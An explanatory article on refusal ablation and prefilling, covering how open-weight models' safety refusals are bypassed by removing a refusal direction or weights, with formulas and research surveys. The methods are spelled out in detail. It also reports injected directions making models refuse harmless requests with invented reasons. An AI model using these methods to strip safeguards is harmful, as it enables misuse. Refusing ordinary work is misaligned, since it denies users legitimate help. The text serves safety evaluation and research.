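# Refusal Ablation and Prefilling: How Open-Weight Language Models Are Tested With Their Refusals Bypassed

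## What are open-weight models, refusals and these two techniques?

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. Before release, most developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon or malware. Anyone who has the weights can bypass that training. Refusal ablation and prefilling are two ways to do this, and both take little computing power. Refusal ablation removes a signal inside the model that leads to a refusal. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's answer. Attackers can use both techniques, and so can safety evaluators, who want to know how much a model could help someone who had bypassed its refusals.

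### Text, one token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. It repeats this step hundreds of times to produce an answer of several paragraphs.

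The model predicts each token from the whole sequence so far and keeps no separate record of which tokens it generated and which ones someone else inserted.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, explains that chat models continue a sequence of tokens just as models without chat training do. A fixed pattern called a chat template formats that sequence as a conversation. It wraps each message in control tokens, markers that show where the message starts and stops and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or the "system" (general instructions, usually at the top). Templates vary from model to model, even between two models built from the same original, and a model performs far worse with the wrong markers.

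After the user's message, the software typically adds a marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. If the software leaves the marker out, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

After the marker, the software can also add the first few words of the reply, and developers have ordinary reasons for doing this. In an example from Hugging Face, a user wants an answer in JSON, a structured data format. The developer supplies the opening bracket and the first field name, and the model fills in the rest without any preamble. Some models also write out their reasoning before the final answer, in a separate block marked by the template, and software can start that block too. In Hugging Face's tools, supplying the start of the final answer closes the reasoning block, so the model goes straight to answering.

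### Inside the model

Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes from its weights and the input text, so they change with each input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a long list of numbers. In each layer, an attention component moves information between token positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector that passes through the layers as the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays there for later layers to read, unless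 one of them cancels it out. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Elhage and colleagues did their detailed analysis on toy models with one or two layers and no MLPs, so their account of what particular components do may not apply to large models. Large models do have the additive stream, because it is part of the architecture.

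A vector of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space with as many dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a recognisable concept. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues note in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that many researchers suspect models represent concepts in roughly this way. Earlier work had found directions for concepts including truth, sentiment and humour. Researchers can measure how far an activation points along such a direction. They can also add more of it to the stream or remove it, and every later layer then works from the altered version. Removing the refusal direction reduces refusals, and adding it causes them.

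### What safety training changes

Developers build a model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes for non-specialists. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the computing power. Over weeks or months, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and acquires most of the knowledge it will ever have. The result, called a base model, has not been trained to behave as an assistant. It may well continue a harmful request with a harmful answer, because such text exists and the model has learned to continue text.

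Refusals mostly come from post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example conversations, including some in which the assistant declines. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates answers and the training process rewards the kind that people prefer. Direct preference optimisation also trains the model towards preferred answers, but it uses pairs of better and worse answers and skips the separate reward step. All three methods adjust the weights so that a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a harmful request.

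Refusals often begin with the same few phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two chat models a set of harmful requests, and more than 90% of the answers began with one of a few stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am unable". They argue that safety training changes a model's output mainly over those first few tokens. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still lists deeper alignment as an open challenge.

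The available evidence suggests that most of what a model learns in pretraining survives later training, though the studies are uneven. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation to make a language model less toxic. The model kept its toxic capabilities but learned to bypass them, and the researchers could bring the old behaviour back with a simple change. However, they used GPT-2 medium, which is tiny by current standards, and they studied toxicity, which isn't the same thing as refusal.

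*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence, because it compares newer base models with their post-trained versions. Du and colleagues copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one to see which positions and layers encoded the fact. These locations were almost identical before and after post-training, but the refusal direction differed. This fits the idea that post-training mostly adds a layer of behaviour and leaves the underlying knowledge in place, though the post-trained models also developed some new representations of facts. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise reports both the theory that fine-tuning is only a "thin wrapper" and a finding that it can sometimes add new capabilities.

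*Safety Pretraining* (2025) tested whether the timing of safety training matters. The researchers trained one model with warning labels on unsafe text throughout pretraining, and another with the labels only in later fine-tuning. After further training on harmless maths problems, the second model gave harmful responses almost four times as often as the first. The paper concluded that safety measures added after pretraining "do not amount to unlearning".

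A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to answer. A model that never learned something can't reveal it even when its refusals are gone, so some developers filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results so far.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

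How much refusal training matters depends on who runs the model. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send in text through a website or a programming interface. The developer can filter requests and answers for harmful content, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. If these measures fail, it can change the model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. If OpenAI stopped distributing that model, existing copies would still work.

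Someone who downloads the weights controls everything around the model, and the developer doesn't see what they do with it. A developer can ship filters along with an open-weight model, but the user doesn't have to run them. The user can also write or omit the system instructions, put any text into the chat template, and read and change the activations while the model runs. They can edit the weights and pass the result on to others. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already circulate in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

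That leaves the training inside the weights as the main protection, and the user can change that too. The same access gives open models much of their value, because outside researchers can study how a model works and test it without asking the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

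Open-weight and hosted models overlap, because a company can host an open-weight model behind its own filters, and some hosted services let customers write the start of the assistant's reply.

### The two techniques, defined

Refusal ablation removes the refusal direction from a model's residual stream, so later layers no longer receive the signal that leads to a refusal. This can be done while the model runs, which leaves the weights unchanged, or permanently by editing the weights. The permanent form is called abliteration.

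Prefilling means writing the first tokens of the model's reply in advance, typically as words that signal agreement, so that the model continues from them instead of generating its own opening. It doesn't change the user's request or the model's weights.

Both count here as white-box techniques, meaning they use access to the model's weights, its activations or its decoding process (the procedure that turns probabilities into text). A black-box jailbreak has no such access and must get past refusals through a prompt or a conversation alone. Prefilling is a borderline case because it requires control over the start of the answer but no understanding of the model's internals. If a hosted service offers prefilling, the person using it doesn't need the weights either.

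### A short history

In 2023, researchers who wanted to get past the safety training of open models mostly either ran long automated searches for a prompt that worked or fine-tuned the model on harmful examples. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, noticed that the prompt searches assumed an attacker could write only in the user's part of the template, a restriction that open models don't have. They used a second model without safety training to write the beginning of a compliant reply, which the target model then continued. These "priming attacks", which most people now call prefilling, worked on early open chat models without any search. Vega and colleagues also pointed out that a service is protected if it assembles the template on its own server and lets users supply only their messages. They cautioned that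 a successful attack sometimes produced only very general information, or possibly even incorrect information, though they did not measure quality.

Arditi and colleagues published the refusal-direction paper in June 2024. In each of 13 open chat models, they found a single direction whose removal sharply reduced refusals. Adding the direction increased refusals, and one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Their method for removing the direction permanently required no further training or examples of harmful answers, unlike the fine-tuning attacks of the year before. Qi and colleagues published their paper on shallow safety training also in June 2024, and it offered an explanation of why prefilling works.

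At first, most studies of prefilling covered only a handful of models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 models from six providers with 23 kinds of opening. They obtained harmful responses from every model, and for a few models they compared the responses with those of abliterated versions. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) tested both techniques on models that had received extra training intended to make their safeguards survive tampering.

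In July, *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) studied ablation in 24 models, the largest with a trillion parameters. At that size, the refusal signal was spread widely across the model, and the narrow edits used in earlier work were no longer enough. This raised the possibility that newer models were becoming harder to ablate. In November, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent releases with their predecessors and found that the newer models were not uniformly harder to ablate.

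## How does removing a refusal direction stop a model refusing?

Refusal ablation works because, in many models, most of the signal that leads to a refusal lies along a single direction in the model's activations. Once the component along that direction is removed, the later layers receive an activation that in this respect resembles the one for an ordinary request, and the model tends to answer. Finding the direction takes two averages and a subtraction, and removing it takes a projection.

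### Concepts as directions

Researchers were treating directions as concepts long before chat models existed. Older language systems gave each word a fixed vector, called an embedding. In 2013, researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so adding a single "male to female" vector to "king" should give a result near "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, think this finding probably did much to popularize the idea. But the pattern was inconsistent. With one set of embeddings, 75% of such analogies came out right on one test and less than 30% on a larger one.

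*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) identified a gender subspace (a small set of directions) in word embeddings and changed the vectors so that a gender-neutral word such as "nurse" would be equally far from "he" and "she". The method also aimed to preserve associations that are part of a word's definition, such as the one between "man" and "father". Refusal ablation makes a similar kind of edit to a language model's activations.

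An activation can represent many concepts at once because a vector can extend along many directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation for the Matterhorn, which extends far along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak, and perhaps along one for the Matterhorn itself. Ideally, removing one of these directions would leave the others unchanged.

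The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models store concepts as directions. Its strong version, that every feature is a direction, looks false. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists counterexamples, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and numbers, which some arrange in a spiral when they add. Plenty of evidence supports the weak version, that some features are directions, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular feature is one. Whether a linear readout works can also depend on how the feature is described. When researchers tried to read the board from inside a model trained on the game Othello, a linear readout for "black or white" was right only 62–75% of the time, while one for "mine or yours" reached 99%.

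So nobody could assume that refusal would have a direction. Someone had to look for one in actual models and test it.

### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues used a method called difference in means. They ran a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, recorded the activations at the same point in the model, and averaged each set. Call the harmful average μ and the harmless average ν. The difference is

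r = μ − ν

and dividing r by its own length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 that keeps only the direction.

Averaging the activations within each set cancels most of the differences between individual requests, such as whether a harmful request concerns fraud, malware or disinformation. Subtracting one average from the other keeps only what separates the harmful set as a whole from the harmless set.

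A direction computed by contrasting harmful and harmless instructions can also capture accidental differences between them. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The researchers had computed a separate "harm direction" from activations at the last token of each instruction, but decided not to use it as a comparison for the refusal direction because it may have reflected how the instructions ended.

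Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart would also give a direction. It might separate them better, but the direction that separates best isn't always the best one to edit. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which studied true and false statements, explains that a common kind of classifier can miss the truth direction when the statements also vary along another feature. Difference-in-means directions classified statements about as accurately as the classifier's, and editing along them changed the models' outputs more. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) also found signs that the direction most correlated with truth might not be the one that causes truthful answers.

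At least one study has replicated the truth result. *MURANO* (2026) measured how much of the gap between a model's "true" and "false" scores an edit could close. Adding the direction to false statements closed 88% of the gap, compared with 85% in the original study, and subtracting it from true statements closed 98%, compared with 97%.

*Diff in means*, a post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, also gives a theoretical argument that applies even if the labels are partly wrong or the model relies on a concept that only overlaps with the one the researcher had in mind. It proves that if a linear readout of the activations, meaning a weighted sum β·x plus a constant, predicts the labels better than a constant guess would, then β must have a positive dot product with the difference in means. Moving an activation along r therefore shifts every such readout the right way, including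 the unknown one that the model relies on. No other direction has a better worst case. However, the proof assumes a linear readout, and the later layers of a real model needn't read the activations linearly.

### Removing it, with a worked example

To remove the direction from an activation x, one first measures how far x extends along it. This is the dot product r̂ᵀx: multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the part of x that lies along the direction, and directional ablation subtracts that part:

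x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Whatever x was, x′ has no component along r̂. Everything at right angles to r̂ stays the same.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the activations average (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). If a new harmful request has the activation (5, 5), its component along the direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8), or (4.2, 5.6), from the activation leaves (0.8, −0.6).

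| Activation | Before | Component along r̂ | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful request | (5, 5) | 7 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Harmful average | (4, 5) | 6.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Harmless average | (1, 1) | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |

Removing the component along r makes the two averages identical, because they differed only along r. According to EleutherAI, neutralising the difference in means is both necessary and sufficient to erase all the linearly available information about a binary concept. After the edit, no weighted sum of the entries can distinguish harmful from harmless better than a constant guess, though a nonlinear computation still might. This guarantee applies only at the point in the model where the averages were taken, because elsewhere the two sets may differ along other directions.

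The last row of the table shows how ablation can cause side effects. The harmless average lost a component of 1.4, although harmless requests needed no change. Ablation sets the component to zero for every input, and zero isn't necessarily the normal value for a harmless request.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) designed the method in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* to address this problem. They argue that plain ablation assumes without justification that a concept is absent at the zero vector, even though typical activations often lie far from zero. Their method removes the component along the refusal direction, then adds back the harmless average's component. In the example, this adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8), which returns the harmless average to (1, 1) and puts the new request at (1.64, 0.52) instead of (0.8, −0.6). They tested the method on ten models. One was a recurrent network,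 which carries a running memory forward instead of using a transformer's attention. Plain ablation made that model produce gibberish, while the corrected version produced coherent text.

The problem seems to have been small for the transformers in the original work. Arditi said in online comments that most harmless prompts have a component near zero along the refusal direction, while harmful prompts have a strongly positive one. For an ordinary request, the 1.4 would then be close to 0, and ablation would change little.

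He gave this as one reason why ablation works much better than simply subtracting a fixed amount of r from every activation. In the toy example, subtracting (3, 4) would move the harmless average to (−2, −3), where its component along r̂ is −3.6, well outside the range of either set. His team had tried fixed subtraction and couldn't consistently get past refusals while keeping the model coherent.

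*Inference-Time Intervention* points out that shifting an activation along any direction inevitably distorts other information encoded there, so even a well-centred edit can have side effects. Arditi and colleagues also ran capability tests, which help measure how much this matters in practice.

### Why editing the weights does the same thing

The ablation described so far happens while the model runs. Software intercepts what each component adds to the residual stream and removes the part along r̂. A one-time change to the weights can achieve exactly the same result.

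Each component adds to the stream through a matrix of weights. Call the matrix W, and call the component's internal numbers h, so that the component adds Wh. Ablating that contribution gives

Wh − r̂(r̂ᵀWh) = (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)h

The bracket on the right contains only fixed numbers. Someone can therefore calculate it once and store the result in place of W:

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Each column of W is a vector that the component can add to the stream in varying amounts. The edit removes the part of each column that lies along r̂, so every column becomes orthogonal (at right angles) to the refusal direction. Researchers therefore call the method weight orthogonalisation.

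The equivalence depends on the residual stream being a sum. If none of the terms has a component along r̂, neither does their sum. Suppose the activation (5, 5) is the sum of two contributions, (2, 1) and (3, 4). Their components along r̂ are 2 and 5, which add up to the 7 found earlier. Ablating them separately gives (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 0), which add up to (0.8, −0.6), the same result as before.

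In a real model, later components read the altered stream, so they calculate different values of h than they otherwise would. But they read the same altered stream under both methods, so their contributions still match. Arditi and colleagues prove the equivalence in an appendix. It holds only if the edit covers everything that writes to the stream, including the matrix that supplies the tokens' starting vectors. Arditi described the weight edit as "just a nice trick" for implementing the ablation.

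Because abliteration changes the model's weights, the edited model runs in ordinary software without extra code to intercept its activations, and people can share it like any other model.

### The founding experiment

Before looking for a direction, the researchers tried to trace the "refusal circuit", the particular components that produce a refusal. They found its rough outlines but struggled to learn much from them, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the informal write-up they posted in April 2024 before the paper. They then tried a higher level of description and hypothesized that many different harmful requests produce one intermediate feature, which puts the model into a "should refuse" mode. If so, erasing the feature should block refusals, and injecting it should cause them.

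Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They computed a separate direction for each model from that model's activations.

To test erasing the direction, the researchers used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark whose ten categories include malware, fraud, physical harm and disinformation. They generated answers with and without the ablation, checked each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier model to judge whether it contained harmful content. With the ablation, refusals fell sharply in every model, and the models gave unsafe answers to requests they had previously declined.

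They needed both scores because a model can also stop refusing when it is broken. Arditi gave the example of a model that can only repeat the word "turtle". Its output would contain none of the listed refusal phrases, but the classifier would mark it as safe. If the ablation had only broken the models, refusals would have fallen without an increase in harmful content.

In the injection test, the researchers gave the models harmless instructions and added the refusal direction to the activations. They matched the amount to the average level that harmful requests produce, so the activations stayed at a strength the model reaches in normal use. The models began refusing ordinary requests. In one example from the April 2024 write-up, a model declined to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that such a list would be unethical and potentially harmful.

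This second result did not surprise the researchers, since earlier work had increased refusals by adding a direction. Their main contribution was an edit that removed refusals consistently and left the model coherent.

### Why it takes both tests

A direction can separate harmful from harmless requests well without affecting the model's behaviour, because later layers might not use it. Intervening on the direction can test whether it affects behaviour, but a single intervention can be misleading.

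Arditi had already run into this in earlier work on a single chat model. His team could trigger a refusal by setting the outputs of a few attention heads, the subunits of an attention component, to what they would have been on a harmful request. But when the team switched those heads off and gave the model a harmful request, it still refused strongly. The heads were sufficient for a refusal but not necessary, so the model must have had other routes to refusing. If the team had run only the first test, it could have mistaken one route for the whole mechanism.

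Erasing the direction can stop a model refusing without showing that the direction itself produces refusals. A refusal might depend on many things, and disrupting any of them could prevent it. Injecting the direction deals with much of this objection. If adding it while the model processes a harmless request produces a recognisable refusal, the direction must do more than keep the model working.

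The two tests were also partly independent, which strengthens the evidence. According to the April 2024 write-up, the researchers chose each model's direction only for how well removing it bypassed refusals, so they had not selected it for its ability to cause them. For the published paper, they also screened candidate directions for their ability to cause refusals, which makes the paper's second result a little less independent.

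Later researchers have added controls. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) tested whether removing any direction might reduce refusals simply by adding noise. In two of its models, removing up to ten random directions left the refusal rate unchanged, but in the smallest model, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 22% to 45%. So the control generally worked, but removing even random directions may disrupt a small enough model.

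*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) repeated both of the original tests and got the same results, then checked how specific the effect was, using questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security. Removing the direction made the model less likely to refuse the questions it usually declined when it had to answer in its own words. The edit hardly changed the probability of the correct letter when the model only had to pick a letter from a list of options. Damage to the model's knowledge of these topics should have lowered that probability.

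Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give a reason for caution about this evidence. They studied an earlier experiment that had made a model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The original method did far worse when they applied it to 16 random heads, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special. They then used an optimisation procedure to find the best possible edit at each location. With these edits, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training the whole model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own.

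The random-direction control for the refusal direction resembles the one that misled people about truthfulness. It compares a carefully computed direction with arbitrary ones, so it doesn't test whether an optimised edit somewhere else would work equally well. But difference in means finds the refusal direction without such optimisation, so the result is harder to dismiss as something a powerful enough search could have produced anywhere.

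The experiments give good grounds to think that the direction controls refusals in the models tested, but they don't show that it is the only place where refusal is represented or the only means of controlling it. Later work has found several directions with similar effects. In one newer model, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that projecting out the refusal direction at a single layer raised the refusal rate from 62% to 78%. An evaluator who only wants to remove refusals can accept this uncertainty, as long as they check that the edit worked on the model they are testing.

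### What does the direction represent?

The name "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect when someone adds or removes it. Arditi and colleagues make no claim about what the vector means inside the model, though they suggest in their April 2024 write-up that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no human interpretation. Their method can't determine which, because harmful requests are also likely to be refused, and a difference in means doesn't separate the two properties.

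Asked whether safety training creates the refusal direction, Arditi said that preliminary results suggested instead that base models already learn some feature for harmfulness, which safety training then makes use of. If so, post-training mainly connects recognising harm to declining to help. That would fit with how easily the connection can be broken. However, Du and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that the refusal direction itself had changed.

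*Finding features causally upstream of refusal*, a short follow-up project that Arditi worked on, divides refusal into three stages. The model computes a refusal signal from the request, the signal travels along the refusal direction, and later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. The original experiments dealt with the middle stage, and the other two remain poorly understood.

The follow-up looked at how the refusal signal arises in one small model. The researchers wrote three requests that the model would only just agree to answer and calculated which earlier features would most increase the signal. For a request about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, one of these features was for infectious disease. When they strengthened it, the model refused and mentioned the danger of creating a pathogen. Adding the refusal direction itself also produced a refusal, but with different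 content. The three requests were handpicked, and the researchers expect the method to work only on borderline cases, but the result suggests that the direction combines many separate reasons for concern into one signal. If so, removing it could stop all of those reasons from triggering a refusal, and the person removing it wouldn't need to know what they are.

The model's stated reasons for refusing are weaker evidence of why it refused. Arditi agreed with a commenter that models often produce a plausible justification afterwards that has little connection to the actual cause. The model that declined to list machine-learning books also gave a reason, but it declined because the researchers had added a vector.

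### How ablation differs from fine-tuning

The older fine-tuning attacks also change the weights, but through training. Software computes gradients, which measure how a small change to each trainable weight would affect the likelihood of the desired answers. It then adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely and repeats the process many times. Computing gradients takes more memory than running the model. The attacker usually also needs example answers in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

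For ablation, the model only has to process the two sets of requests, and everything after that is averaging and subtraction.

Despite this, ablation and fine-tuning reduced refusals almost equally when Arditi and colleagues compared them directly. The unmodified model had a refusal score of 0.95, meaning that 95% of its answers to harmful requests contained a refusal phrase. The score fell to 0.01 with ablation and to 0.00 with fine-tuning.

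A bigger difference between the techniques is that fine-tuning can also teach a model new material, because the example answers contain information, while ablation only removes a direction. If an ablated model answers a dangerous question correctly, it must have drawn on what it had already learned or on the request itself. This is useful to know when the purpose is to measure the original model.

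The researchers judged in 2024 that publishing their method added no new risk, because cheap fine-tuning attacks already existed and developers had released the corresponding base models without safety training. One of the project's supervisors had assumed that anyone who cared enough would fine-tune a model, but he later wrote in a comment on the April 2024 write-up that he "was wrong on that one". By then, about 5,000 models on Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names, and three had more than 100,000 downloads each. He guessed that ablation spread because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because other people had written good software and tutorials for it. He still thought that models without refusals would have been available either way.

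## Is refusal really controlled by a single direction?

Removing one direction is often enough to stop a model refusing harmful requests. This doesn't show that the model represents refusal along only one direction, or that the direction represents "refuse" rather than "this is harmful". People often conflate these three claims when they talk about "the refusal direction".

The original method always returns exactly one direction, so it could not have shown whether there were others. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction at each layer and at several token positions, and kept the one whose removal reduced refusals most, subject to a few checks. One check excluded the final layers, because removing a direction there might only stop the model from writing "I" or "As", the words that open many of its refusals.

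### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started with a random vector and used gradients to adjust it, without changing the model's weights. They wanted adding the vector to make refusals steadily more likely, and removing it to make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its answers to harmless ones unchanged.

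The vectors they found bypassed refusals about as well as the difference in means and had smaller side effects. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the loss of accuracy was 40% smaller on average. So the difference in means is not the only direction that works well.

They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Take N unit vectors b₁, …, b_N at right angles to each other and combine them:

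r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

The set of all such r is a cone. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between the two vectors, so it contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The definition excludes negative amounts because moving backwards along a refusal direction would reduce refusal.

To test each cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it and measured how well removing each one suppressed refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. But as the number of dimensions rose, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and this happened at lower dimensions in small models than in large ones.

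### Why a right angle doesn't mean independence

It is tempting to count the dimensions of a cone as separate refusal mechanisms. If r and the unit vector v are at right angles, then r·v = 0, and removing v from an activation x leaves its component along r untouched:

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x

But this is true only at the point of the edit, which may cause later layers to write less along r. Wollschläger and colleagues took the difference in means and a refusal direction at right angles to it, and found on 128 harmful requests that removing either one weakened the other in later layers. This might partly explain why removing any one of several directions can be enough.

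They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change how strongly the activations point along the other at any layer. Several refusal directions met this standard. Each new one was less effective than the last, but all were more effective than random vectors. In a two-billion-parameter model, removing several together also worked better than removing one, as one would expect if they belonged to different mechanisms.

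Wang and Veitch's warning applies here, because a powerful enough search can find an effective edit in a place the model doesn't normally use. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by optimising strings of text to suppress one of their independent directions. The strings suppressed the direction, and the model answered 36% of the harmful requests, about as many as when the researchers removed the direction itself. But they had also optimised the strings to produce an agreeable answer, so suppressing the direction may not fully explain the result. They also caution that they trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

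### Families of similar directions

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, think refusal may occupy an extended region of activation space, which many similar directions describe better than a few perpendicular ones.

They used a self-organising map, a grid of points that training spreads across the data while keeping neighbouring points close together. They fitted 16 points to the activations from 4,000 harmful requests, then subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from each point to get 16 directions. A map with one point settles close to the average of the harmful activations, so the difference in means is the simplest case of their method. Many of the 16 directions were moderately or strongly aligned with each other and with the difference in means.

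The researchers tested eight models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. In every model, removing two to seven directions led to harmful answers on more of the requests than removing one did, by 6 to 73 percentage points. In one model, removing a single direction produced no harmful answers, while removing several produced them for 59% of requests.

Some of the gain from using several directions may come from the search used to choose them. Piras and colleagues chose each combination through a search of over a hundred trials, each scored by a judge model, and reported the best number of directions for each model. They didn't tune the single direction in the same way. The single-direction baseline is also uncertain. In one model, Piras and colleagues had no success with a single direction and could not reproduce the success rate of about 23% that Arditi and colleagues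 had reported.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of directions beyond which adding more no longer helps to cause or suppress refusals. They counted only coherent answers as successes. For safety refusals in two models, with three and eight billion parameters, that number was one. Three ways of extracting a direction worked about equally well. In the smaller model, removing three or more directions began to make the answers incoherent.

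These results conflict less than they seem to. Both teams tested the same three-billion-parameter model, which showed the smallest gain of Piras and colleagues' eight models. One direction may capture nearly all of refusal in some models and much less in others. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports an intermediate result, in which removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

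Evidence from different languages supports the single-direction account. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) found that a refusal direction computed in one language covered by a model's safety training can also be used to bypass refusals in other languages.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline harmless requests, for example when they lack the information or ability to answer, or when the request is too vague. If a single direction controlled all refusals, these refusals should share that direction with safety refusals.

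Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters each. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the model they analysed most closely, similarities between categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions computed from different samples of requests within the same category had similarities of about 0.95 or more, so the differences between categories weren't just noise.

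Yet adding these directions had much the same effect. At full strength, ten of the 11 made each model refuse at least 88% of harmful requests and 85% of harmless ones, up from half of each. The refusals differed in wording, with some directions producing refusals that stressed that the model isn't human and others producing ones that cited missing context or discussed the law. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control over whether the model refuses and differ mostly in how they make it refuse.

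At full strength, however, the models refused nearly everything, which left little room for the directions' effects to differ. At a moderate strength, one model refused between 38% and 82% of harmless requests, depending on the direction.

Removing directions gave less clear results. In one model, no single category's direction removed more than about 14% of refusals across all categories. In its main results, the paper reports that a direction described as a mixture of all 11 categories removed 70% to 87%, which it presents as evidence of a large shared component. But according to its appendix, those figures come from the best of several sets of requests, one of which came from a single dataset. Evenly mixed sets averaged 27% to 46%, and the result depended heavily on which requests the researchers sampled.

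The models' internal features give better evidence for a shared component. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of 11 categories, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused requests from answered ones. Close to 900 features appeared on every list. However, they compared most categories against the same pool of harmless requests, which may have inflated the overlap.

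*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made a more tightly controlled comparison. It used 213 sets of four requests, with the requests in each set sharing a topic and nearly the same wording. One request was unanswerable, for instance because it concerned a fictional person. Another was unsafe or invaded someone's privacy, and the other two were acceptable versions of the first two. In six models, the directions for unanswerable requests and for unsafe or privacy-invading ones had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

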